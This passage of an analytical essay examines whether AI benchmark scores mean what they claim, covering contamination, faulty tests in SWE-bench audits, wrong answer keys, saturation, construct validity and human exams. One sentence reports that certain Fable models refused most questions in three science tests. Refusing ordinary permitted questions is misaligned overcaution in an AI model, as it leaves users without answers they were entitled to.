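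The results for DeepSeek-R1 look like a marking error. It got 29% of the MMLU questions right, barely better than guessing, and never restored a missing word or option exactly, but it had the highest rate of rough matches. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that it had memorised the ideas without the wording. A simpler explanation is that the test harness didn't separate R1's answers from the long reasoning it writes first, which would contain many of the right words by chance.

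For the remaining experiment, GPT-4o reworded 100 questions. In one version it replaced names with descriptions, so the reader had to work out who or what the question was about. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 54.5% on this version. Memorised wording or the extra step of reasoning could explain the drop. When the same results are broken down by subject, the average for the originals is 66.0%, which would make the drop 11.5 points instead of 7.0. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

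The cleanest way to check whether a model has already seen the questions is to write new ones after it has finished training. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic problems modelled on GSM8K. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading ones did about equally well on both sets. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites a more extreme case in which GPT-4 solved ten of ten older Codeforces problems and none of ten recent ones.

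Ten problems is a small sample, but that gap is too large to be explained by chance. Smaller drops are harder to interpret because the new questions may be more difficult. Image classifiers did worse on the second ImageNet test set even though its makers had followed the original method. Once new questions are published, later models may also have seen them.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

In SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark built from real bug reports, leaked answers and faulty grading affected the same tasks. OpenAI created it in 2024 to fix an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench, whose tests sometimes rejected correct solutions. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 original tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that this review had missed many problems.

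By then the record score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only repairs written in a particular way, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

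One task is to change how Pylint, a program that checks Python code, shows data types in diagrams. The tests import a function called get_annotation, but the task description never mentions that name. A programmer who writes a correct fix but gives the function another name will fail, because the import breaks before the fix is tested. Another task comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original programmers fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

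Since 59.4% of 138 is 82, at least 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty, or about 16%. If faulty tests always reject correct work and the other 418 tasks are sound, the highest possible score is

418 ÷ 500 = 83.6%

The record of 80.9% would then be less than three points from the ceiling, with only about 13 solvable tasks left to gain.

But models can score above that ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82, only 51 tasks are out of reach and the ceiling is closer to 90%. One of the 31 comes from the web framework Django, and its tests require a setting named edit_only that the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from around version 4.1 of Django and predicted that the hidden tests would check for it.

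A leaked answer therefore helps most on a faulty task. A good programmer can solve a sound task without it, but may have to guess an arbitrary name to pass a faulty one, while a model with access to the original repair can copy the name. A score well above 84% would be harder to attribute to programming skill than one just below it, although a model could produce some of the names by following a project's usual style.

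OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks, for up to 15 turns each, to see what they had memorized. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the description and the repair, including line numbers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 gave the exact condition that a repair had added. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed them.

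OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements in models' real-world software development abilities", and stopped reporting them. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because OpenAI published its most striking examples of recall but didn't count how many tasks each model had memorised. Nobody can therefore tell how much of the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% came from memorisation. Still, the company was criticising its own benchmark, which makes the audit easier to trust.

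The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, not to the other 362. The tests for those may have the opposite fault and be so lenient that bad code passes. An audit of failures can't find this fault, because someone, such as a project's maintainer, has to review the code that passed.

Stanford HAI reports that performance on this benchmark rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. That figure is a percentage of a human baseline, not of the 500 tasks, so it doesn't conflict with the 80.9%.

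### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer tasks. It had questioned the models and found some leaked material there, but much less than in the earlier benchmark, and no model could recite a complete repair. By the time OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

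This audit began with an automated filter that examined every task and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running the tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

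If models always failed broken tasks, none could score much above 70%, yet the best one scored 80.3%, passing about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the lower count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56.

The engineers judged that about 69 tasks, 9.4% of the benchmark, were broken mainly because their tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. These probably don't account for all 105. The model may have guessed or remembered what the other tests required, or the engineers may have been too quick to call a task broken.

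Tests that are too strict lower a score and tests that are too lenient raise it, so a reader can't correct the 80.3% by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Faulty tests also distort comparisons between models, because one model can outscore another by guessing what the tests check, a skill that isn't useful to a software company.

### Wrong answers and bad marking

Exam-style benchmarks have simpler answer keys, but those contain mistakes too. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) devised a quick way to find them from models' results. If weak models tend to get a question right and strong models tend to get it wrong, the question may be flawed. They calculated how closely success on each question correlated with success on the others, picked the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, and asked experts to check them.

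On GSM8K, 42 of the 50 questions were flawed. Stanford HAI's AI Index reports a 42% error rate for the benchmark, which appears to be this count misread as a percentage. An earlier review had marked 88 of the 997 questions (about 9%) as invalid, and the new method found another 16.

Many of the faults were in the marking rather than the questions. One GSM8K problem is to calculate how much Peter pays for 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each. The harness accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", even though prices in the question have two decimal places. The researchers judged about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions invalid, nearly all because of marking faults like this. A different harness could fix those faults without changing the benchmark.

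A few bad questions matter little when models score 50%, but they may account for most of the remaining differences between models that score 95%. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last among the models tested on GSM8K, but second after researchers corrected the benchmark.

Humanity's Last Exam has a different problem, caused by how its questions were selected. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025), who led the project for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, wanted questions that the best models couldn't answer, so they tested candidate questions on several models and kept the ones the models got wrong. According to Scale AI, 13,000 questions went to expert review and 3,000 were in the first public release. The exam now has 2,500.

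A question with a wrong answer key passes that filter easily, because a model that answers correctly appears to have failed. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models correctly answer 80% of the rest. The filter keeps 190 of the 950 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 bad ones. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%, and only the human reviewers can lower it.

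Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions using one of those tools and outside experts. It found that published research contradicted the official answer to 29% of them (±3.7 points). *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 questions, and that research supported about half of the answers while another fifth depended on interpretation.

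An answer that contradicts a published paper may still be right, because the paper may be wrong. The exam's maintainers reviewed a health-focused subset themselves and put expert disagreement at 18%, or 25% by a counting method closer to FutureHouse's. Even 18% is high for an answer key, though some of the disagreement may reflect real disputes among specialists. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

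FutureHouse's 29% comes to about 93 of the exam's 2,500 questions, or 3.7%, so these errors alone could move a model's overall score by at most 3.7 points. They can't account for all of Claude Fable 5.1's 7.8-point lead on this exam in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra. If the other subjects had the same error rate, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 71%, and Fable's 65.0% would be close to that.

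### When a test stops separating models

Even a sound, uncontaminated test can become saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this is in 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them taken from developers' own reports. They compared the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is their estimate of the random error in the gap. The index is 1 when the top five models have equal scores, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows larger than chance would explain. The researchers rate saturation as high or very high when the index is at least 0.7, as it was for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Fourteen of those had an index of at least 0.9.

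The number depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the error. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they replaced the number of questions with its square root. On a test with 10,000 questions, the best model might score 90% and the fifth-best 88%. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.44 points for the gap, so the two models clearly differ. Akhtar's version treats the test as if it had 100 questions, which raises the standard error to 4.4 points and gives an index of 0.82, classed as highly saturated.

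When the researchers used the real number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order, but only 18% remained in the same category. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 29. Their finding that larger tests are less saturated partly results from the formula, which gives larger tests a smaller error.

The index doesn't check whether scores are high, either. Five models stuck at 20% would look as saturated as five at 98%. Akhtar and her co-authors call the first situation stagnation and say it can end when someone invents a better kind of model. At 98%, scores have almost no room to rise, but if the test was sound, the models may have mastered the task.

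Many recent benchmarks could no longer be used to distinguish between the best models. Of those released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated in this way, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant.

### Secret questions and fresh ones

Keeping the questions secret is the obvious defence against contamination, and is meant to stop models from memorising the answers. Akhtar and her co-authors advise against relying on it, because private benchmarks in their sample were about as saturated as public ones. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to show that secrecy has no effect. Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether secrecy works, because a secret test will still saturate if models become good at the task.

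Testing a commercial model usually means sending it every question over the internet, so the developer could record them. The benchmark's owner has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep the questions or train on them. Scale AI's private leaderboard, SEAL, tries to reduce this risk by blocking models that may have seen its questions in earlier runs.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. FutureHouse could check Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI could audit both coding benchmarks, because the questions and answers were available. If a secret benchmark had a wrong key for 29% of its chemistry questions, only its owner could notice. The owner may also have a conflict of interest. Scale AI sells training data to developers whose models it ranks, so those models may have practised on tasks much like those in its tests.

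In their paper on private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues propose that benchmark makers keep the questions, answers and exact scoring rules secret but publish the design, including a definition of the ability they want to measure and evidence that the test measures it. The SAT, the American college admission test, works much like this. The College Board keeps the questions it is using secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US standards institute runs its face-recognition tests similarly, keeping the images secret and publishing reports.

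This arrangement would let outsiders criticise what a test is for, but not check whether individual answers are correct. Someone independent would still need to see the questions. A benchmark's owner could give auditors access under a confidentiality agreement, or publish old questions once it has replaced them. Writing replacements is expensive, as Esposito and Zhang emphasise in their model of the benchmark market.

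New questions prevent memorisation for a while, and harder ones can also make a test able to distinguish the best models again. Akhtar and her co-authors recommend replacing questions regularly, making tests larger, publishing margins of error and deciding in advance when to retire a benchmark. OpenAI suggests simpler precautions for public tests, such as password-protecting the files and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it. A canary string works only if developers search for it, and it doesn't help them find a blog post that discusses the questions but leaves out the string.

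Replacing questions also makes scores from different dates harder to compare, as happened when Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index. The benchmark's owner can deal with this by running older models on the new questions, if developers still offer those models.

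## Whether a test measures the ability it names

A benchmark can have unseen questions and a correct answer key and still measure something other than the ability in its name. A test of "reasoning" might mostly measure knowledge. A company that chose a model for its reasoning score could then find that the model does poorly on problems that no textbook covers.

Psychologists faced this difficulty long before AI researchers did. Nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so psychologists had to work out what evidence would show that a test measures such traits.

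### Where the idea of construct validity comes from

In their classic paper *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) point out that some tests don't need a theory of what they measure. An employer who has job applicants arrange blocks doesn't care about that skill itself. The test is useful if the applicants who do well turn out to be good workers, whatever the reason. A test can also be a sample of the ability that matters, as when a teacher picks 20 words from a list of 500 to find out how much of the list a class can spell.

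A claim that a test measures a quality such as anxiety is harder to justify, because no list of questions defines anxiety and no single outcome proves it. Cronbach and Meehl call such a quality a construct. In their example, scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) A psychologist can use the scores to predict sweating without deciding what the test measures. But if the psychologist says that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition instead, and that ambitious students sweat when they fail.

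More evidence can help decide between the two. In the example, the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is (0.45) and with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking (0.55). They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Similarly, a claim that a benchmark measures reasoning needs evidence that the benchmark's scores correlate more strongly with scores on other reasoning tests than with scores on memory tests.

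A test can become more trustworthy than the judgement people first checked it against. People began to trust early thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot or cold. The readings then proved more consistent than the sense of touch, and physicists eventually explained why. Similarly, a user's disappointment with a high-scoring model doesn't necessarily refute the benchmark. But thermometers were supported by years of other evidence, which few benchmarks have.

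Messick, a researcher at the American testing organisation ETS, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. For example, an MMLU result can be good evidence that a model knows a lot but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

In Messick's account, a test can mislead by leaving out part of the ability (construct underrepresentation) or by letting something unrelated to the ability affect the marks (construct-irrelevant variance). Construct-irrelevant variance can lower marks, as when a history exam is written in difficult prose and poor readers score below their knowledge of history. It can also raise them, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. In much the same way, contamination can raise a model's score, and a harness can lower it by rejecting "$7.00" because the answer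 key has "$7".

Michael Kane, another theorist of educational testing, turned these ideas into a procedure. Anyone who wants to use a score first writes out the argument that leads from the test answers to the final decision, including every step, then looks for evidence for each one. The four premises that connect a 90% score on a law exam with drafting contracts form such an argument.

### Can any test measure general ability?

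In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticise AI researchers for treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to general ability. They argue that no dataset can stand for ability in general, because every dataset is finite and somebody assembled it in a particular place for a particular purpose. They illustrate this with a 1974 Sesame Street picture book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum's rooms have odd themes, such as carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

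A finite test can still measure a broader ability. The teacher's 20 spelling words do so because the teacher has the full list and can draw a fair sample from it. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that general intelligence covers, so nobody can say whether a benchmark samples them fairly. This is a strong objection to calling any score a measure of general ability, but not to narrower claims. Raji and colleagues want benchmarks tied to specific, well-described tasks, alongside other methods such as a systematic search for a model's failures.

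Claims about what benchmarks measure have become broader. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) traces the change. MMLU was introduced in 2020 to measure the knowledge a model picks up in training. The 2024 paper on its successor, MMLU-Pro, described MMLU and two other benchmarks as measures of "general intelligence", although their creators had not claimed this.

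MMLU's composition makes it hard to defend as a measure of intelligence. According to Sühr and colleagues, it has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If every question counts equally, a model that improves by 10 percentage points in law gains about 1.3 points overall, while the same improvement in chemistry adds about 0.2. These weights reflect how many questions the students who compiled MMLU could find, and no theory of intelligence justifies weighting law nearly six times as heavily as chemistry.

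### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers to find out how well benchmark makers support their claims. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" (large language model) or "language model", which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, removed unsuitable papers, leaving 522. From these, 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what it was supposed to measure, its tasks, how it scored answers and what its makers claimed.

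Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from whatever data was easiest to get. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

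Even the 53.4% is a lenient count, because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Stronger evidence was less common, with about 35% of the papers comparing their benchmark with others for similar abilities and 31% comparing it with a more realistic setting.

The exact percentages are a little uncertain. When two reviewers judged the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and anything from after 2024. Still, if most benchmark makers do test their claims, the reviewers must have misjudged a great many papers. Eriksson and colleagues also list problems with construct validity among the systemic flaws of benchmarking.

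Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the ability precisely, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative items, and explain the limits of any older dataset they reuse. They also recommend that benchmark makers prepare for contamination, report uncertainty, study the mistakes models make, and give reasons to think the test measures what they say it does.

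A benchmark's items should be representative of the ability it names. Candidates take the AIME mathematics contest without a calculator, so its problem writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses AIME problems has the same easy numbers, and a high score on it is weak evidence of how well a model handles awkward ones.

Bean and colleagues applied their checklist to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that its makers described as useful for probing "informal reasoning". A model can fail a problem by misreading the story, choosing the wrong steps or getting a multiplication wrong. GSM8K's makers noticed the risk of arithmetic errors and gave their own model a calculator, but the benchmark doesn't include one, so other people's results may depend on whether they supplied one. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school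 mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning. That seems sensible, although it doesn't address the marking faults that later researchers found.

### GPQA Diamond and the word "reasoning"

Few exam-style benchmarks have appeared in launch tables as often as GPQA Diamond, a set of doctorate-level science questions. But according to LabIndex, an online guide to benchmarks, GPQA was created for experiments on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Such experiments need questions with known answers that the supervisor can't check alone.

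The questions suit that purpose well. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Skilled people from outside the field spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question, with unrestricted use of the web, and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed. The Diamond set consists of 198 questions on which the experts agreed and most outsiders failed.

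Many people now present it as a test of reasoning. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results page from a company that tests models, says that the questions "require deep reasoning", and *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes them in similar terms. (Developers label other tests just as loosely.) For "graduate-level reasoning" to be an accurate label, at least five things would have to be true:

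1. A model can't answer the questions just by recalling facts, or the questions themselves.
2. A model can't get far by ruling out unlikely options instead of solving the problem.
3. The questions are a fair sample of the problems that graduate scientists reason about.
4. The remaining mistakes are failures of reasoning, and not faults in the questions.
5. Models that do well also do well on other reasoning tests, including ones that need little scientific knowledge.

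From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, a critical commentary, argues that GPQA must test narrow expertise rather than reasoning, because its makers selected questions that clever generalists can't solve. This is half right. A question can defeat a generalist because it needs specialist knowledge, a long chain of reasoning, or both, and the non-experts' 34% score doesn't show which. Their access to the web doesn't show it either, since someone who has never studied organic chemistry may not know what to search for. A language model has read a large part of the specialist literature, so it may simply recall the answer to a question that is "Google-proof" for a physicist.

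*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) offers some evidence that the ability GPQA measures differs by subject. Writing out their reasoning before answering helped models a lot in physics, but they still lagged in chemistry and biology. The study suggests that this is because physics problems often break down into simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology problems may depend more on knowledge. If so, a single GPQA score mixes two abilities in proportions set by the number of questions on each subject. The best models now score above 90% on the whole test, so the gap between subjects can't be as large as it was.

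On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model may be able to reject three without being able to work out the fourth. Removing the options and marking the model's own answers checks for this, but it takes more work because somebody has to decide whether an answer in different words is equivalent. When OpenAI introduced its own science benchmark, FrontierScience, one of its complaints about earlier ones was that they were mostly multiple choice.

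GPQA's Diamond set has 93 questions on chemistry, 86 on physics and 19 on biology. A model could get every biology question wrong and still score 90%, so the overall score is a poor measure of ability in biology. A separate biology score would be imprecise, because each question would count for more than 5 percentage points.

After someone on Twitter found an error in a GPQA question, a research group at NYU wrote that many more questions probably contain mistakes or are ambiguous. LabIndex cites an estimate by Epoch AI that 5% to 10% of the questions in GPQA's Diamond set are invalid and that the highest meaningful score is about 95%. On 1 September 2026, the best score on Vals AI's list was 95.45%, or 189 questions out of 198. At that level, one model may lead another only because its answer to a doubtful question matched the answer key. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

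Comparisons with human experts are uncertain too. OpenAI compares GPT-5.2's score of 92% with an expert baseline of 70%. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* gives the experts' accuracy on the Diamond set as 81.3%, which would cut the model's lead from 22 points to about 11. The comparison also favours the experts in one respect, because each expert answered questions only in their own field, while a model has to answer all of them.

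The fifth condition depends on how the same models do elsewhere, so studying GPQA alone cannot settle it. By itself, the score supports only the more modest claim that a model can pick the right answer to hard, short questions in chemistry and physics. That is still impressive, given that GPT-4 scored only 39% when the benchmark came out in 2023.

Some benchmark makers claim less for their scores. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) draws on Messick and Kane and says that its scores reflect performance rather than underlying competence, although its title uses the word "understanding". It divides its questions among recall, concepts and applied reasoning, and takes its topics from American school science standards, so a reader can see what the test covers.

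Their method also has a weakness that they should have foreseen from the theory. A language model wrote the questions, three others checked them, and the team dropped every question on which the three disagreed. One of the checkers, OSS-120b, was also among the nine models that later took the test. The filter is the reverse of the one behind Humanity's Last Exam. It removes questions that confuse language models, including some that might have revealed a real gap in their knowledge of school science.

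### Why an exam pass means less for a model than for a person

Exams for people seem to avoid many of these problems, because universities and licensing boards have relied on them for decades. When a developer reports that its model has passed one, readers tend to supply an argument like this:

1. People who pass exam E can usually do job J.
2. The model passed exam E.
3. So the model can probably do job J.

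The conclusion doesn't follow, because the evidence for the first premise comes only from people. The premise would have to say that *anything* that passes exam E can usually do job J. No licensing board has evidence for that, because boards have only ever licensed people.

When people take an exam, its usefulness depends partly on abilities it doesn't test. A law exam doesn't test whether a candidate can remember what a client said last week, notice that a document is missing, or ask a colleague for help when a case gets too difficult. The examiners can leave these abilities out because people who know enough law to pass generally have them.

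Suppose a job requires legal knowledge, which an exam tests, and the ability to notice missing information, which it doesn't. If 95% of the people who know enough law to pass can also notice missing information, then 95% of those who pass can do the job. If only 30% of the AI models that know enough law can notice missing information, then a model that passes has only a 30% chance of being able to do the job, even though the exam tests legal knowledge just as accurately. The 30% is hypothetical. Nobody knows the real figure, and the exam can't measure it.

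A test can also understate ability. Anthropic's Fable models refused most of the questions in three science tests that OpenAI ran. A person who did that would get a very low mark, and an examiner might conclude that they knew little science. The same conclusion about these models would probably be wrong.

Sühr and colleagues argue that an exam score may not measure the same thing in a model as it does in a person. They compare giving human exams to models to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died. Test makers already accept that the same problem can arise between groups of people, and wouldn't use the SAT, which they designed for older adolescents, to assess young children.

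The technical name for the missing condition is measurement invariance. It means that a score has the same relationship to the underlying ability in both groups. Write X for the score, ξ for the ability and g for the group. A test is invariant if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F gives the chance of each range of scores. In words, once you know someone's true ability, learning which group they belong to tells you nothing more about the score they are likely to get.

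Psychologists often check this with a simple model of each item on a test:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here αᵢ is the mark a test-taker with zero ability would get, λᵢ is how much the mark rises with ability, and εᵢ is random error. If α or λ differs between the groups, equal scores don't mean equal ability.

The same exam score can reflect different levels of ability in a person and an AI model. As an invented example, suppose legal reasoning and law exam scores are both measured from 0 to 100, and a person's expected score is 20 + 0.7 × legal reasoning. An AI model that has read far more law can gain more marks without reasoning, so suppose its expected score is 50 + 0.4 × legal reasoning. If both have an expected score of 76, the person's legal reasoning is 80 and the model's is 65.

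Researchers have checked for invariance mostly with personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises several such studies. In one, three language models given a standard questionnaire often agreed with both a statement and its opposite, a bias of up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. People's answers to items about the same trait rise and fall together, but the models' answers lacked this structure. In other work, rewording the prompt could produce nearly the opposite personality.

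A faulty measurement of this kind can look normal. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to every statement. The questionnaire scores half the statements in reverse, so those 4s become 2s and the average is 3. Sühr and colleagues note that human averages on the same traits range from about 2.9 to 3.7. A careless reader might therefore conclude that the model has an ordinary human personality.

A law exam has right answers, so a model can't pass it by agreeing with everything. The personality results are therefore a reason to check whether exam scores mean the same for models as for people, but not proof that they don't. Sühr and colleagues want to stop evaluating AI with human tests altogether. That seems too strict if the tester only wants to know whether a model can answer such questions, and Sühr and colleagues accept that comparisons with people can offer insight into what models can do.

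### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known result of this kind is GPT-4's 2023 bar exam score, which OpenAI placed at about the 90th percentile. A percentile depends on the comparison group. In a 2024 re-analysis, Eric Martínez pointed out that the 90th percentile fits a comparison with people who take the exam in February. Many of them are retaking it after failing in July, and as a group they score lower than candidates overall. He then estimated GPT-4's percentile against other groups.

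| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | GPT-4's percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | – |
| July candidates | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. The bottom row is the most relevant to a client comparing the model with a lawyer, because people who failed the exam can't practise. Among those who passed, GPT-4 ranks near the middle overall but well below most on the essays, which look more like legal work than the multiple-choice section does.

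Correcting the percentile makes the comparison with people more accurate, but it can't show that the score means the same for GPT-4 as for a lawyer. A person at the 48th percentile of those who passed has a licence and can usually do the job. GPT-4 would not have shown that it could keep track of a client's case for six months, even if it had truly scored at the 90th percentile.

Later models have done better on legal exams. In 2025, law professors at the University of Maryland gave OpenAI's o3 grades from A+ to B on eight of their final exams. Such results leave much less doubt that a model can pass, but they add little evidence that it can do what lawyers do. Medical exams are similarly limited as evidence that a model can treat patients.

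### Can a model do well on many hard tests without the ability?

Defenders of benchmarks can reasonably point to high scores across many different tests. A model might have a trick for one test, such as a memorised answer key or a knack for multiple choice, but it is much less likely to have a separate trick for each of 50 hard tests in different formats and subjects. If it does well on enough of them, the simplest explanation is that it has the ability. Cronbach and Meehl reasoned similarly when they took several different correlations as evidence that a test measured anxiety.

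The reply works only if the tests differ enough that the same shortcut won't work on many of them. Correlations among scores can help show whether the tests differ enough, but altered and newly invented tasks check this more directly, because a shortcut learned from familiar tasks should fail when the rules change.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with invented languages. "Stochastic parrot" is a popular name for the idea that a language model only recombines surface patterns in its training text, such as which words tend to follow which. The researchers described the rules of the invented languages in plain English and gave no examples of correct output. They chose features that are rare or unknown in real languages, so that a model relying on familiar word patterns would tend to get the answer wrong.

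Researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen, one of which reasons before it answers, and collected 50 outputs from each for every rule. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most models followed most of the rules. Some models produced translations that exactly matched a complicated answer key, which is very hard to do by copying common phrases.

The results are strong evidence against the claim that these models can *only* copy surface patterns. They are much weaker evidence about how well a model reasons, because a model that follows a strange rule in some of its 50 attempts is enough to show that the ability exists but would be no use to a translator. Zimmerman and colleagues say they have not shown that this ability resembles human understanding. They have published only part of their planned analysis, and GPT-4o is well behind the best models of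 2026.

The best of the newer models answered consistently across the four variants of each prompt in Humanity's First Exam, which is hard to explain by memorised wording. When Reddy and Karmakar replaced names in MMLU questions with descriptions, older models lost some accuracy but kept most of it.

ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games are a harder test because a model has to discover the rules by playing. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked second in Vals AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, with 95.2%, but scored only 7.8% on the games with the standard harness. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored less than one point higher on GPQA Diamond, according to OpenAI, and 55 points higher on the games.

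GPQA Diamond was saturated by then and couldn't have shown a large gain, and the harness caused part of Sol's trouble. Even so, a near-perfect score on "deep reasoning" in science didn't predict that Sol would do so badly at working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. This is evidence against giving GPQA Diamond such a broad label. But Astra's result supports the defenders of benchmarks, because a model probably couldn't solve most of these games without some ability to infer new rules.

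How much a collection of tests can prove depends more on their variety than on their number. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* lists four features that the usual tests share: they use only text, they are easy to mark, each task is short, and human experts initially outperform models. A model could do well on 50 such tests and still be unable to read an engineering drawing or complete a project that takes several weeks.

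## Whether one general ability lies behind the scores

If models that do well on one test also did well on nearly all others, a buyer could judge a model by a few of the scores published at its launch and ignore the rest. Psychologists found a similar pattern in people more than a century ago, using a statistical method called factor analysis. AI researchers have since applied the same method to benchmark scores.

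### How factor analysis works

Suppose five models take three tests.

| Model | Arithmetic | History | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| D | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| E | 80% | 90% | 50% |

The order changes a little from test to test, but D and E are mostly strong and A and B are always weak. Arithmetic scores correlate at 0.80 with both history and coding scores, which correlate at 0.70 with each other.

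Factor analysis tries to explain such correlations with a small number of hidden quantities, called factors. The simplest version has only one. If x is a model's score on a test, in standard deviations above or below the average, then

x = λf + e

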